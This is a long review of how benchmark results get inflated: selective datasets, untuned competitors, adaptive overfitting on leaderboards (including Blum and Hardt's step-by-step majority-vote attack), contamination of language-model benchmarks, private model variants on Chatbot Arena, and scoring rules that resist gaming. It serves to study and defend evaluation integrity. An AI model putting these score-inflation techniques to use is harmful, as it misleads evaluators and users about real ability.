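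Ullmann, Beer and colleagues (2022), in *Over-optimistic evaluation and reporting of novel cluster algorithms*, tested Rock, a clustering algorithm that Beer had helped to design. They scored it by how well its clusters matched the true groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. They then used a search program to look for the version of each dataset on which Rock beat the best of four competitors by the widest margin. The search took only 100 steps per dataset, about as many as a researcher could do by hand.

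On Two Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, the search selected 1,000 points with a fairly high level of noise. Rock scored 0.788, which was 0.358 more than the best competitor. With less noise, Rock no longer beat DBSCAN, a widely used algorithm from 1996. At one of those lower levels, Rock still matched DBSCAN on some of the 100 random versions of the data, so an author who generated the data only once could have missed the difference.

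Rock's lead on the chosen version also depended on leaving competing methods untuned. With standard settings, DBSCAN scored 0.0007 on that version, so an author could have reported a large lead for Rock using only accurate numbers. After Ullmann and colleagues tuned DBSCAN's two settings, it scored 0.830 and beat Rock, whose standard setting was already the best one.

Published papers often compare new methods with weak competitors. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed to solve certain equations faster with machine learning than with standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the comparison was unfair to the numerical methods. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) surveys papers on choosing informative variables and finds that new methods beat their competitors in between 33% and 100% of comparisons.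 This win rate falls as the number of datasets or competitors grows.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect of dataset choice directly by ranking 13 forecasting methods on every possible selection from a common pool of datasets. Forecasting papers typically use three to six datasets.

| Datasets reported | Methods that could be shown as the best | Methods that could be shown in the top three |
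|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not stated | 77% |

Using more datasets lowers the risk of naming the wrong winner, but slowly. Roque and colleagues estimate that going from three datasets to six cuts that risk by about 40%.

The choice of datasets can also make a method with no real advantage win. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a method for comparing time series that discards the first quarter of each one. It beat the baseline on all twenty datasets selected for the example, but it is no better than the baseline across the whole archive. Running it on the remaining datasets therefore removes its advantage, which is not the case for Islander.

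### How new methods fare in neutral comparisons

These demonstrations show what authors could do. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) looked for signs that authors do this in 27 published papers. The papers concern methods for cleaning data from a microarray that measures DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA. For each pair of methods, the study compared the verdict in the paper that introduced the newer method with the verdicts in later papers by people who had developed neither.

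The newer method was better in 18 of 19 comparisons (95%) in the papers that introduced it, but in 64% of 77 comparisons in later, neutral papers. When Buchka and colleagues counted every separate test within the papers, the figures were 83% and 61%. A rate of 50% would mean the new methods were no better than the old ones, so there was progress, but less than the original papers suggested.

The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their study. They did not search the literature systematically, the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral, and they recorded only which method won, not by how much. Many of the comparisons also come from the same papers, so the usual calculations of statistical uncertainty do not apply.

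The drop could also have causes other than bias. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022), Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues took two pairs of new methods and tested each method with the datasets, competitors and metrics from the paper on the other method in its pair. Three of the four methods did worse, mainly because of the datasets.

One of them, PINSPlus, sorts cancer patients into groups. In its own paper, it found groups with significantly different survival on 25 of the 34 datasets and clearly beat its competitors. On the rival paper's ten datasets, it was among the three worst methods by the same standard. PINSPlus's own paper had covered the same ten types of cancer, and the method had succeeded on nine of them. The difference seems to lie mostly in how the two teams prepared the data, much as it did for the human pancreas. An author who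 knows a method well may prepare data in a way that suits it without looking for a flattering result.

Neutral benchmarks such as OpenProblems evaluate every method on the same datasets, with the same metrics and weights. This removes most of the choices that let developers report selectively, but a fixed rule that they all know in advance is also the easiest to tune for, which encourages overfitting to the metrics. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), which proposes permanent, growing benchmarks for statistical methods, acknowledges this risk for leaderboards based on aggregate scores.

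### Should all users have the same weights?

One reply is that rankings should change with the weights, because users want different things. In *Benchmarking strategies for cross-species integration of single-cell RNA sequencing data*, the three best methods for mixing cells from different species were scVI, Harmony and one version of Seurat. The three best for conserving biology were scANVI and two versions of Seurat, so only one method is on both lists. A biologist who wants to match cell types between mouse and human could reasonably choose a different method from a biologist looking for cell types that only humans have.

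Nießl and colleagues (2021) likewise recommend putting less emphasis on one overall ranking and more on each method's strengths and weaknesses. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* suggests that users look up results for data like their own, such as data with a similar sample size or share of missing values.

A benchmark could support such choices by reporting the weight at which two methods swap ranks. In the earlier invented example, one version of a method scores 0.70 for biology and 0.50 for batch correction, and another scores 0.62 and 0.65. The two tie when biology has 65% of the weight. The second version wins at scIB's 60%, but a user who prefers 70% would choose the first. For scANVI and scVI on the fetal lung atlas, the scores that Wang and colleagues report give a tie when biology has 24% of the weight, so most users would agree on scANVI, judging by these metrics.

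This defence works only if the user picks the weights for a stated purpose. An author who picks them after seeing the results can describe any weights that make their method win as some user's preference. Nießl and colleagues suggest registering the plan for a benchmark in advance, and hiding the names of the methods from the analysts until the end.

Letting users set their own weights also doesn't fix faults in the metrics. A hypothetical method that combined the best biology mean and the best batch-correction mean that any other method reached on the fetal lung atlas would still score below Islander unless biology had less than about 26% of the weight. Almost every user's weights would therefore still have ranked Islander first, even though it scrambles the relations between cell types.

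## Whether repeated testing overfits a benchmark's data

Developers can test on a neutral benchmark as often as they like, and each score gives them a little information about the test data. A developer who keeps every change that raises the score gradually fits the method to chance features of those data. This form of data overfitting is called adaptive overfitting. Machine-learning researchers found much less of it in their most popular benchmarks than they had expected, after long fearing that it would ruin those benchmarks.

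### How scores leak the answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far a participant can climb a leaderboard with no skill at all. In their example, a competition has 12,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. The public leaderboard uses 4,000 of them, and the organisers keep the other 8,000 for a final test. The attack has three steps:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
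3. For each question, submit the answer that most of these sets give.

Random answers are right half the time on average, but luck puts each set's score on the public questions slightly above or below 50%. The sets above 50% average about 50.6%, so each of their answers to a public question is right with a probability of 0.506. One such answer is barely better than a guess, but a majority vote across many sets is more accurate. If the participant submits 1,000 random sets and keeps the 500 or so that score above 50%, the majority vote is right on about 61% of the public questions, by a normal approximation, but still on only 50% of the other 8,000.

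Rounding the scores gives little protection against the attack, which works on a test set of this size even when the scores are off by up to 0.016. Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places at the time.

In general, if developers choose k methods without looking at any scores, the largest error among their scores on n test items grows with √(log k / n). If they choose each method using earlier scores, the error can grow with √(k / n). Increasing k from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by about 1.4 and the second by 10.

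Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a required margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Suppose the best so far is 0.700 and the margin is 0.008. A submission that scores 0.712 gets its own score back, but submissions that score 0.705 and 0.400 both get 0.700, so the participant can't tell them apart and learns almost nothing from them. Each lucky success also raises the score the next one must beat, so the number of successes grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

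The practical version sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, and it moved no top-ten submission by more than two places. Hiding small differences lost little information, because only two of the nine runners-up differed significantly from the leader.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test sample is small. The Ladder also requires hidden answers, but OpenProblems supplies the labels with its datasets, so developers can calculate their own scores as often as they like.

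### New test sets for old benchmarks

For almost a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, and often tuned the classifiers on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each collection by drawing photographs from the original sources and repeating the original labelling procedure as closely as they could.

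| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New test images | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Fall in accuracy | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Accuracy of the original leader, old and new test | 98.4%, 95.5% | 82.9%, 72.2% |
| Rank of that model on the new test | 1 | 3 |
| Gain on the new test for each point gained on the old | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |

Every model did worse on the new images, but newer models lost less than older ones. If overfitting had caused the drop, newer models should have lost the most, because they had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test images. On CIFAR-10, a method that predates modern networks fell by 12.5 points and the best network by 2.9. The order of the models hardly changed. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), an earlier replication, found the same pattern, with falls of 4 to 10 points.

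Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, the models were almost exactly as accurate as they had been on the original ImageNet.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the ImageNet replication was harder. Recht and colleagues matched new images to old ones by the share of annotators who agreed with the label, but they estimated this share from only a few annotators per image. Agreement was generally lower among the candidates than among ImageNet's images, so if a candidate and an ImageNet image both scored 75%, the candidate was more likely to have scored too high by chance. The same selection effect inflates the score of the best of many noisy methods.

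With 40 annotators per image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues accounted for all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall in accuracy, so adaptive overfitting could explain at most a few points.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions allow a cleaner comparison because their organisers usually split one test set at random. Participants see their scores on the public part during the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. With a random split, a difference between the two scores must come from chance or overfitting rather than from a deliberate choice of harder images.

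*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In most of these, the average gap was within two percentage points, and either score was equally likely to be higher. Even the competition with over 35,000 submissions showed no large effect. Among the top 10% of submissions, whose entrants had the most reason to overfit, the gaps were typically below one percentage point.

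Some overfitting may still have occurred. In the largest contests, gaps between public and private scores were often bigger than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of test items, even a gap too small to matter can be statistically significant.

Five competitions had large gaps. One had not split its data at random, and the others had test sets that were very small or effectively small. For example, one contest's roughly 4,000 brain recordings came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later history of the platform, also finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variance.

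### Why ordinary developers overfit so little

One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that developers who only check whether a new method clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder, because they ignore the small differences that the attack exploits.

Similarity between models also limits overfitting. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas models with the same accuracies but independent errors would match on 62%. A new model that makes nearly the same mistakes as the last one is unlikely to score much higher by luck. Even without this similarity, 50,000 test images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within one percentage point, provided that nobody chose the models by their test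 scores. Similarity raises that number about fourfold.

Mania and colleagues expect that several explanations apply at once, including the number of classes, since guessing the right one of many is harder than guessing between two. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) takes up a proposal by Arora and Zhang to measure how much information it takes to describe a model to an expert who has never seen any test results. A model with a short description can't contain much information from the test set.

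The explanation based on the Ladder is weaker for benchmarks with several metrics. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, give an example with three models and two error rates, where lower is better. The models have errors of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). With equal weights, only the second model improves on an earlier one. If users may choose any weights, each model is best for some choice, so a leaderboard has to report all three.

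With more metrics, many more models can rank as the best in turn, and each report leaks information about the test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that once the number of metrics is about the logarithm of the number of submissions, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. If the metrics are averaged with fixed weights, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, however many metrics there are. A leaderboard that publishes only its average is therefore no more prone to adaptive overfitting than one with a single metric, but publishing the separate metrics increases the risk.

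Allouah and Duchi also attacked four benchmarks for language models, each with five to ten tasks. The attacker submitted up to 32,768 random rules for choosing which of two existing models answers each question, then combined the rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the average score, the attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. This happened in 95% of trials when the leaderboard instead showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

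### Test questions in the training data

Image classifiers could learn about the test set only through their scores, unless someone trained them on it. Language models are trained on web text, which may include the test questions and answers. This is called contamination, and it can raise a model's score even if its developers have made no earlier submissions to the leaderboard.

*CoEval* (2026) shows how much overfitting can inflate a benchmark score. A model with half a billion parameters, trained to memorise 200 public science questions, scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o mini, a much stronger model, scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

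Real leaderboards seem to be less affected. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) ranked 47 public models on 3,691 questions from four benchmarks, then ranked them again on paraphrases of the same questions. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. The correlation was 0.972 when newly written questions were used instead of paraphrases.

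The test can detect cheating. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two models that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions fell by 10 and 17 places. The test missed a model trained on the paraphrases, but the newly written questions revealed that kind of training. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination among the public models was mostly uniform, raising their scores by similar amounts without changing their order.

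However, these models date from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 era, several generations ago, so the result may not hold for current ones. A high correlation across 47 models of very different ability is also weak evidence about the few at the top, where a move of three places can change the winner.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of reasoning, provides more recent evidence. Across 47 model configurations, scores on its public and private questions had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public ones. But the public questions were probably too new for many models to have trained on them.

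Testing on fresh questions doesn't detect every way of preparing for a benchmark. Gordienko and colleagues distinguish contamination from "training on the test task", in which developers use their knowledge of a benchmark's tasks in training but don't include any test items in the training data. For example, a developer might train a model on thousands of new questions in the benchmark's format. The model would do just as well on a fresh set in that format, although it might have improved little at anything else.

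### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The Arena estimates a score for each model from these votes. Because users keep asking new questions, the Arena should be harder to overfit than a fixed test.

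From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 comparisons and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which Meta tested shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Meta's total was 43 when the separate vision leaderboard was included. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 variants then published one model, which ranked second.

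The size of the advantage is disputed. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depend on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

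In a real test, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replies that the difference is within the margin of error, but a developer who may publish the better of two noisy scores benefits from that error. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. This is well below the 100 points in the simulation, but more than the 17-point difference between the two copies.

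Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Part of that difference may be real. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version, and in a statement quoted by The Decoder it calls optimising for users' preferences "a positive thing".

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. They also disagree about fairness. LMArena says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some companies knew they could test privately.

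The platform, now called Arena, still allows private variants. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that a model tested before its release keeps a preliminary score until enough new votes have come in. This removes most of the advantage from lucky votes. It doesn't remove the advantage of tuning a model to please voters, because new voters will probably like the model too. LMArena described the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in 2025 as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

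Another experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how such tuning can work. They trained three copies of a model on the same amount of data, but with different shares of conversations from the Arena.

| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The share of wins on it more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell slightly. LMArena notes that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The MMLU result doesn't prove that the gain wasn't real, since training on conversations may improve conversation without adding exam knowledge. But the gain was specific to questions like the Arena's, and testing on fresh questions from the same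 users would not have revealed this.

### From test items to averaged metrics

The machine-learning results and ERA's results on new atlases both make it less likely that high averages on single-cell benchmarks come mainly from repeated use of the test data.

However, the evidence from images and Kaggle may understate the risk of overfitting in biology. OpenProblems has over 1.7 million cells, but they come from only six atlases, and cells in the same atlas share donors, laboratories and labelling decisions. It resembles the contest with 4,000 recordings from seven people in this way. The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge leaderboard used only 50 silenced genes.

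More data would settle that question but would not show whether the average measures the right thing. The studies above all kept the same metric when they changed the data. Recht and colleagues still counted correct labels on their new photographs, Roelofs and colleagues used each contest's own metric for both scores, and Xiao and Cheng marked the answers to their reworded questions in the same way. This is a small concern for image classification, where assigning the right label is most of the task, but a serious one for integration, as Islander's high scores on one atlas after another showed.

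## Whether other scoring rules and hidden metrics resist gaming

New data do not fix a faulty metric, so organisers who want to prevent metric overfitting have to change the scoring. They can combine the metrics by a rule other than the mean, or hide some of the metrics from developers. Most of these defences stop one kind of gaming, and several make another kind easier.

### Means, minimums and votes

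Suppose method A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three metrics, and method B scores 0.6 on all three.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 | A |
| Number of metrics won | 2 | 1 | A |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.67 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 | B |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | B |

The two rules that use only ranks ignore how badly A fails on the third metric. A could drop from 0.1 to 0 there and still win. Taking the minimum rules out every trade that lowers a method's worst score, but the result then depends on a single metric, including its noise and faults.

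Scoring each method by the lower of its two group means would have put scANVI (0.633) just above Islander (0.616) on the fetal lung atlas. A geometric mean with 60/40 weights would have kept Islander ahead, 0.75 to 0.66. Islander would have lost under the first rule only because it mixed batches slightly less well, not because it damaged the biology.

The geometric mean multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, so proportional changes count instead of absolute ones. If A's weak score rises from 0.10 to 0.11, one of its strong scores can fall from 0.90 to 0.82 without lowering the mean. Under the arithmetic mean, the strong score could fall by only 0.01. The geometric mean therefore encourages developers to work on their weakest metric, but when a score is near zero, a tiny gain can offset a large loss elsewhere. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 on one metric, which may be just noise, offsets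 a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 on another.

The Human Development Index changed to this rule in 2010. The old index was the average of three scaled components, and the new one is the cube root of their product (Anand 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). The index's makers, replying to critics in the NYU Development Research Institute's *What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa*, explain that they wanted "imperfect substitutability", so that an improvement counts for more in the components where a country has less.

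The new formula rewarded balance. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2010*, it helped Laos and Morocco, which had made moderately high progress on both income and the other components, onto the list of the ten fastest improvers. But it also implied that a year of life in Zimbabwe was worth 51 cents, because income there was so close to the bottom of the scale that a tiny rise had a large effect on the index. Ravallion calculated that the switch lowered the implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. Under the new formula, that value was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher.

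Single-cell benchmarks would run into the same problem. scIB's scaling gives the worst method on each metric a 0, and a single 0 makes the whole geometric mean 0. In the earlier comparison of three methods under scIB's rule, all three would tie at zero. In OpenProblems, Harmony would always score 0 because of its missing values for variable genes. Organisers could replace zeros with a small constant, but the choice of constant would affect the score. For a method with 0.8 on twelve metrics and a zero on the thirteenth, a constant of 0.01 gives a score of 0.57, and 0.001 gives 0.48.

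The geometric mean also doesn't stop developers from exploiting one component. SPEC, a consortium that runs processor benchmarks, scores a computer by the geometric mean of its speeds on a set of programs. In one test with ten programs, doubling the speed of one raises the score by 7%, compared with 10% under an arithmetic mean of equal speeds. In a note on one of the affected results, SPEC (2023) ruled that a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, had used prior knowledge of one program's code and data to speed it up. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* identifies the compiler as Intel's and puts the overall gain at a single-digit percentage. A newer and slightly faster processor, tested with a compiler that lacked this optimisation, scored higher on nine of the ten programs but clearly lower on the tenth.

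SPEC's remedy was a rule that optimisations must be widely applicable. SPEC stopped publishing results that used Intel's optimisation and attached a warning to more than 2,500 existing results, but Intel had already removed the optimisation from its compiler.

### How hard it is to rig a ranking

Rank-based rules have a better record against a different attack, training on the test data. Gordienko and colleagues compare a leaderboard to an election in which the datasets are voters and the models are candidates. A developer trains on some of the datasets, each at a fixed cost, which moves the developer's model to the top on those datasets and changes nothing else. The researchers ask whether the developer can put the model in first place overall without exceeding a budget.

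This matches a known problem in election theory called shift bribery, in which someone pays voters to move one candidate up their lists. Gordienko and colleagues use this match to study two common scoring rules. Under the Borda count, a model gets one point on each dataset for every model it beats. The mean win rate is the average share of rivals that a model beats, and it ranks models the same way as the Borda count if there are no ties.

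For both rules, finding the successful choice of datasets that takes the least effort is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The problem is hard because different rivals are strong on different datasets. A dataset that helps the developer catch one rival may do little against another, and the choice has to work against all of them at once. The plain mean avoids this difficulty because the developer can start with the datasets where the score has the most room to rise.

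Gordienko and colleagues also calculated how many datasets each model would need on two real leaderboards, MMLU (22 models and 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks).

| Rule | MMLU: subjects needed by the median model | BIG-Bench Hard: tasks needed by the median model | BIG-Bench Hard: models that need five tasks or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 0.98% |
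| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 0.49% |

To win under pairwise majority, a model must do at least as well as each rival on at least half of the datasets. The mean win rate is clearly the hardest rule to rig for a typical model. The last column is more relevant for models already close to the top, whose developers have the most to gain from cheating. For those models, the mean win rate only halves the number that could win easily, and pairwise majority reduces it by more.

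NP-hardness protects a benchmark less than it might seem to, because it concerns the worst cases and real leaderboards are small enough for standard optimisation software, which produced the numbers in the table. When all datasets cost the same, a fast algorithm can also find a solution that never needs more than one and a half times the minimum number of datasets plus one. If ten datasets are enough, it finds a solution with at most 16. A developer who doesn't care about the cost can train on every dataset.

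The result also depends on each dataset needing separate work. The same trick can raise all metrics that share an ingredient. On the fetal lung atlas, Islander beat each other method on at least eight of the twelve metrics, so ranking methods by pairwise majority across the metrics would have put it first.

### Diverse metrics make rankings less stable

Under rank-based rules, adding a new model can also change the order of the models already listed. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treat each metric as a voter and rank language models on accuracy, response time and output length. On one MMLU subject, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth by average rank. Claude 3 Opus fell below GPT-3.5 when they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 existing models but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57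 subjects. A developer could exploit this by entering weak models that push a rival down.

Pairwise majority avoids this problem because it compares two models without reference to any others, but its results can form a cycle. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of three metrics and found cycles in 51 subjects.

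The circles disappear if the models can be placed in a line so that scores on each metric have one peak and fall steadily on either side. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested. Benchmark organisers can therefore check whether majority voting will work before they adopt it.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured this instability in 18 benchmarks. They define diversity as how much the tasks' rankings of the models differ. For the 11 benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for additions from the rest that would change the order most. In over half of these benchmarks, they could move a leading model by at least half the length of the list.

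Researchers replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones in the seven benchmarks that use average scores. This shrinks the differences between models on that task but should keep the models in the same order. The more diverse a benchmark was, the more its overall ranking changed, with a correlation of 0.96 by one measure and 0.77 by another. The researchers could move a model by up to 33% of the length of the ranking on SuperGLUE, whose tasks are similar, and by up to 86% on the more varied Open LLM Leaderboard.

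These are worst cases from a search that could randomise up to 99% of a task's answers. With averages, shrinking the differences on a task also effectively lowers its weight, so it is reasonable for the ranking to change. Still, the trade-off limits what organisers can achieve by adding metrics. The more a new metric differs from the existing ones, the better it protects against gaming, but the more the winner depends on the weights.

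### Thresholds, bounds and gates

A threshold disqualifies any method that scores below a set value on some metric. In the example at the start of this section, a threshold of 0.2 on every metric would exclude A. Its developer could then adjust it to score 0.85, 0.85 and 0.2, which would pass the threshold with the same mean as before. Thresholds prevent complete failure on a metric, but developers can still trade one metric for another above the threshold. Thresholds are also hard to set. A threshold at the baseline would have excluded almost everyone from the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge.

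Clamping limits each metric to a fixed range before averaging. *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) uses clamping in STEMBENCH, a set of twelve research problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience for AI agents. Where a problem has several score components, it limits each to between 0 and 1 so that no agent can inflate its total by driving one component to an extreme. In OpenProblems, BBKNN's scaled iLISI was 35 on one dataset. Without clamping, that value alone would have added 0.45 to BBKNN's average over all 78 values.

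When a metric's score has a lower bound, a method that has already reached the bound can do even worse on that metric without lowering its average score. This happened with the mean absolute error in the Virtual Cell Challenge.

STEMBENCH closes part of this gap with what Avanesyan and colleagues call gates. In two problems, an agent has to infer physical conditions on the Sun from polarised light. It could reproduce the observed spectrum well with the wrong physical values, so the score uses the term √(R × F), where R measures recovery of the right values and F measures consistency with the spectrum. An agent with F = 1 and R = 0.04 gets 0.20, compared with 0.52 under a plain average. If R is 0, the term is 0 however well the agent fits the spectrum. The gate shares the geometric mean's weakness near zero, since raising R from 0.01 to 0.04 doubles the term.

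Díaz-Mejía and colleagues apply a similar condition to each cell. Under their KNI score (K-Neighbors Intersection), a cell fails if too many of its nearest neighbours come from its own batch. Otherwise the score predicts the cell's type from the neighbours in other batches, and the cell counts only if the prediction is right. Díaz-Mejía and colleagues concede that a network trained on the labels, as Islander was, could game the score, and they recommend it only for methods that don't use the labels.

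The type of neighbour search can also affect scores. On the 11-study collection, plain PCA scores 0.470 with a fixed number of neighbours but 0.004 with a fixed radius, though most other methods change little.

### Publishing every metric

Instead of a single score, organisers could also publish the full set of results, or only the Pareto front, the methods that no other method equals or beats on every metric. Both A and B are on the front, and users can choose between them. This removes the fixed trade-off between metrics that a developer could exploit.

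With many metrics, though, the Pareto front excludes almost no methods. If 13 metrics were unrelated, the chance that one of two methods would beat the other on all of them would be 1 in 4,096, so the front would nearly always include all 25 methods. Real metrics are correlated, which makes the front smaller, but Islander would still be on it because it leads on eight metrics. Publishing more detail also reveals more about the test data, as Allouah and Duchi showed with their attacks.

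Separate results can still show what an average hides. STEMBENCH originally combined three tasks about models of brain activity into one weighted score. Avanesyan and colleagues withdrew that score after the first round of runs because success on one task could mask failure on another, and they now score the three separately. Among the eight AI models in their results, Claude Opus 5 has the best score on five of the twelve problems but does not have the best average in any of the three fields. In neuroscience, it leads on two of the five problems and scores about zero on the other three.

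### Hidden weights and held-out metrics

Hiding the weights of an average gives little protection. If a leaderboard reports exact weighted means of 13 metrics that developers can compute themselves, 13 submissions with sufficiently different results are enough to work out all the weights. Developers may not even need to know the weights to end up optimising for them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI companies that compete on 13 benchmarks without access to the weights. The benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than consumers do, so a company that follows its scores invests in the wrong mix of abilities. This mismatch is built into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

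Held-out metrics protect better against gaming because developers cannot tune a method to a formula they have never seen or received scores from. In single-cell biology, scGraph provided this protection against Islander, though scGraph's designers had that network in mind. The Virtual Cell Challenge came close to a live trial of held-out metrics with its Generalist Prize, which used extra metrics added late and went to a different team.

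*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar test for language models. The researchers divided benchmarks into those that developers probably optimise for and those they probably don't, then estimated each model's ability separately from each group. If developers were gaming the first group, it should give their models higher estimates. The differences between the estimates were not much larger than those from random divisions of the benchmarks, so the test found no statistically significant evidence of gaming.

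This result is reassuring, but it covers many models together, so a few gamed scores might not show up. It also depends on guessing correctly which benchmarks developers care about.

A held-out metric has to measure something the public ones don't, because another comparison of clusters with the same labels would probably have favoured Islander too. A held-out metric also loses value with use, since developers learn something about it from every published result. Organisers can slow this by reporting only clear improvements, as the Ladder does for test data.

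Rotating the metrics is a weaker version of the same idea. Suppose organisers draw three of 13 known metrics at random each year and average them. A method's expected score is then the mean of all 13, so developers have the same target as before, although each year's score also depends on the draw. Rotation helps only if it brings in metrics that developers don't know, and scores from different years are then no longer comparable. Arc Institute made this kind of change for its 2026 contest, and the new metrics removed the reward for enlarging predictions.

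### Running null methods as a routine check

Null methods test the benchmark rather than the methods competing on it. OpenProblems already includes controls, and STEMBENCH runs a baseline without any domain knowledge on each of its twelve problems. The STEMBENCH results show that a raw score can mislead. The baseline scores almost 0 on six problems, but it scores 0.40 on a problem about estimating uncertainty in Higgs boson data, where it gives the same interval every time. The best AI model averages 0.48 on that problem, only 0.08 above the baseline, while a published expert method scores 0.69.

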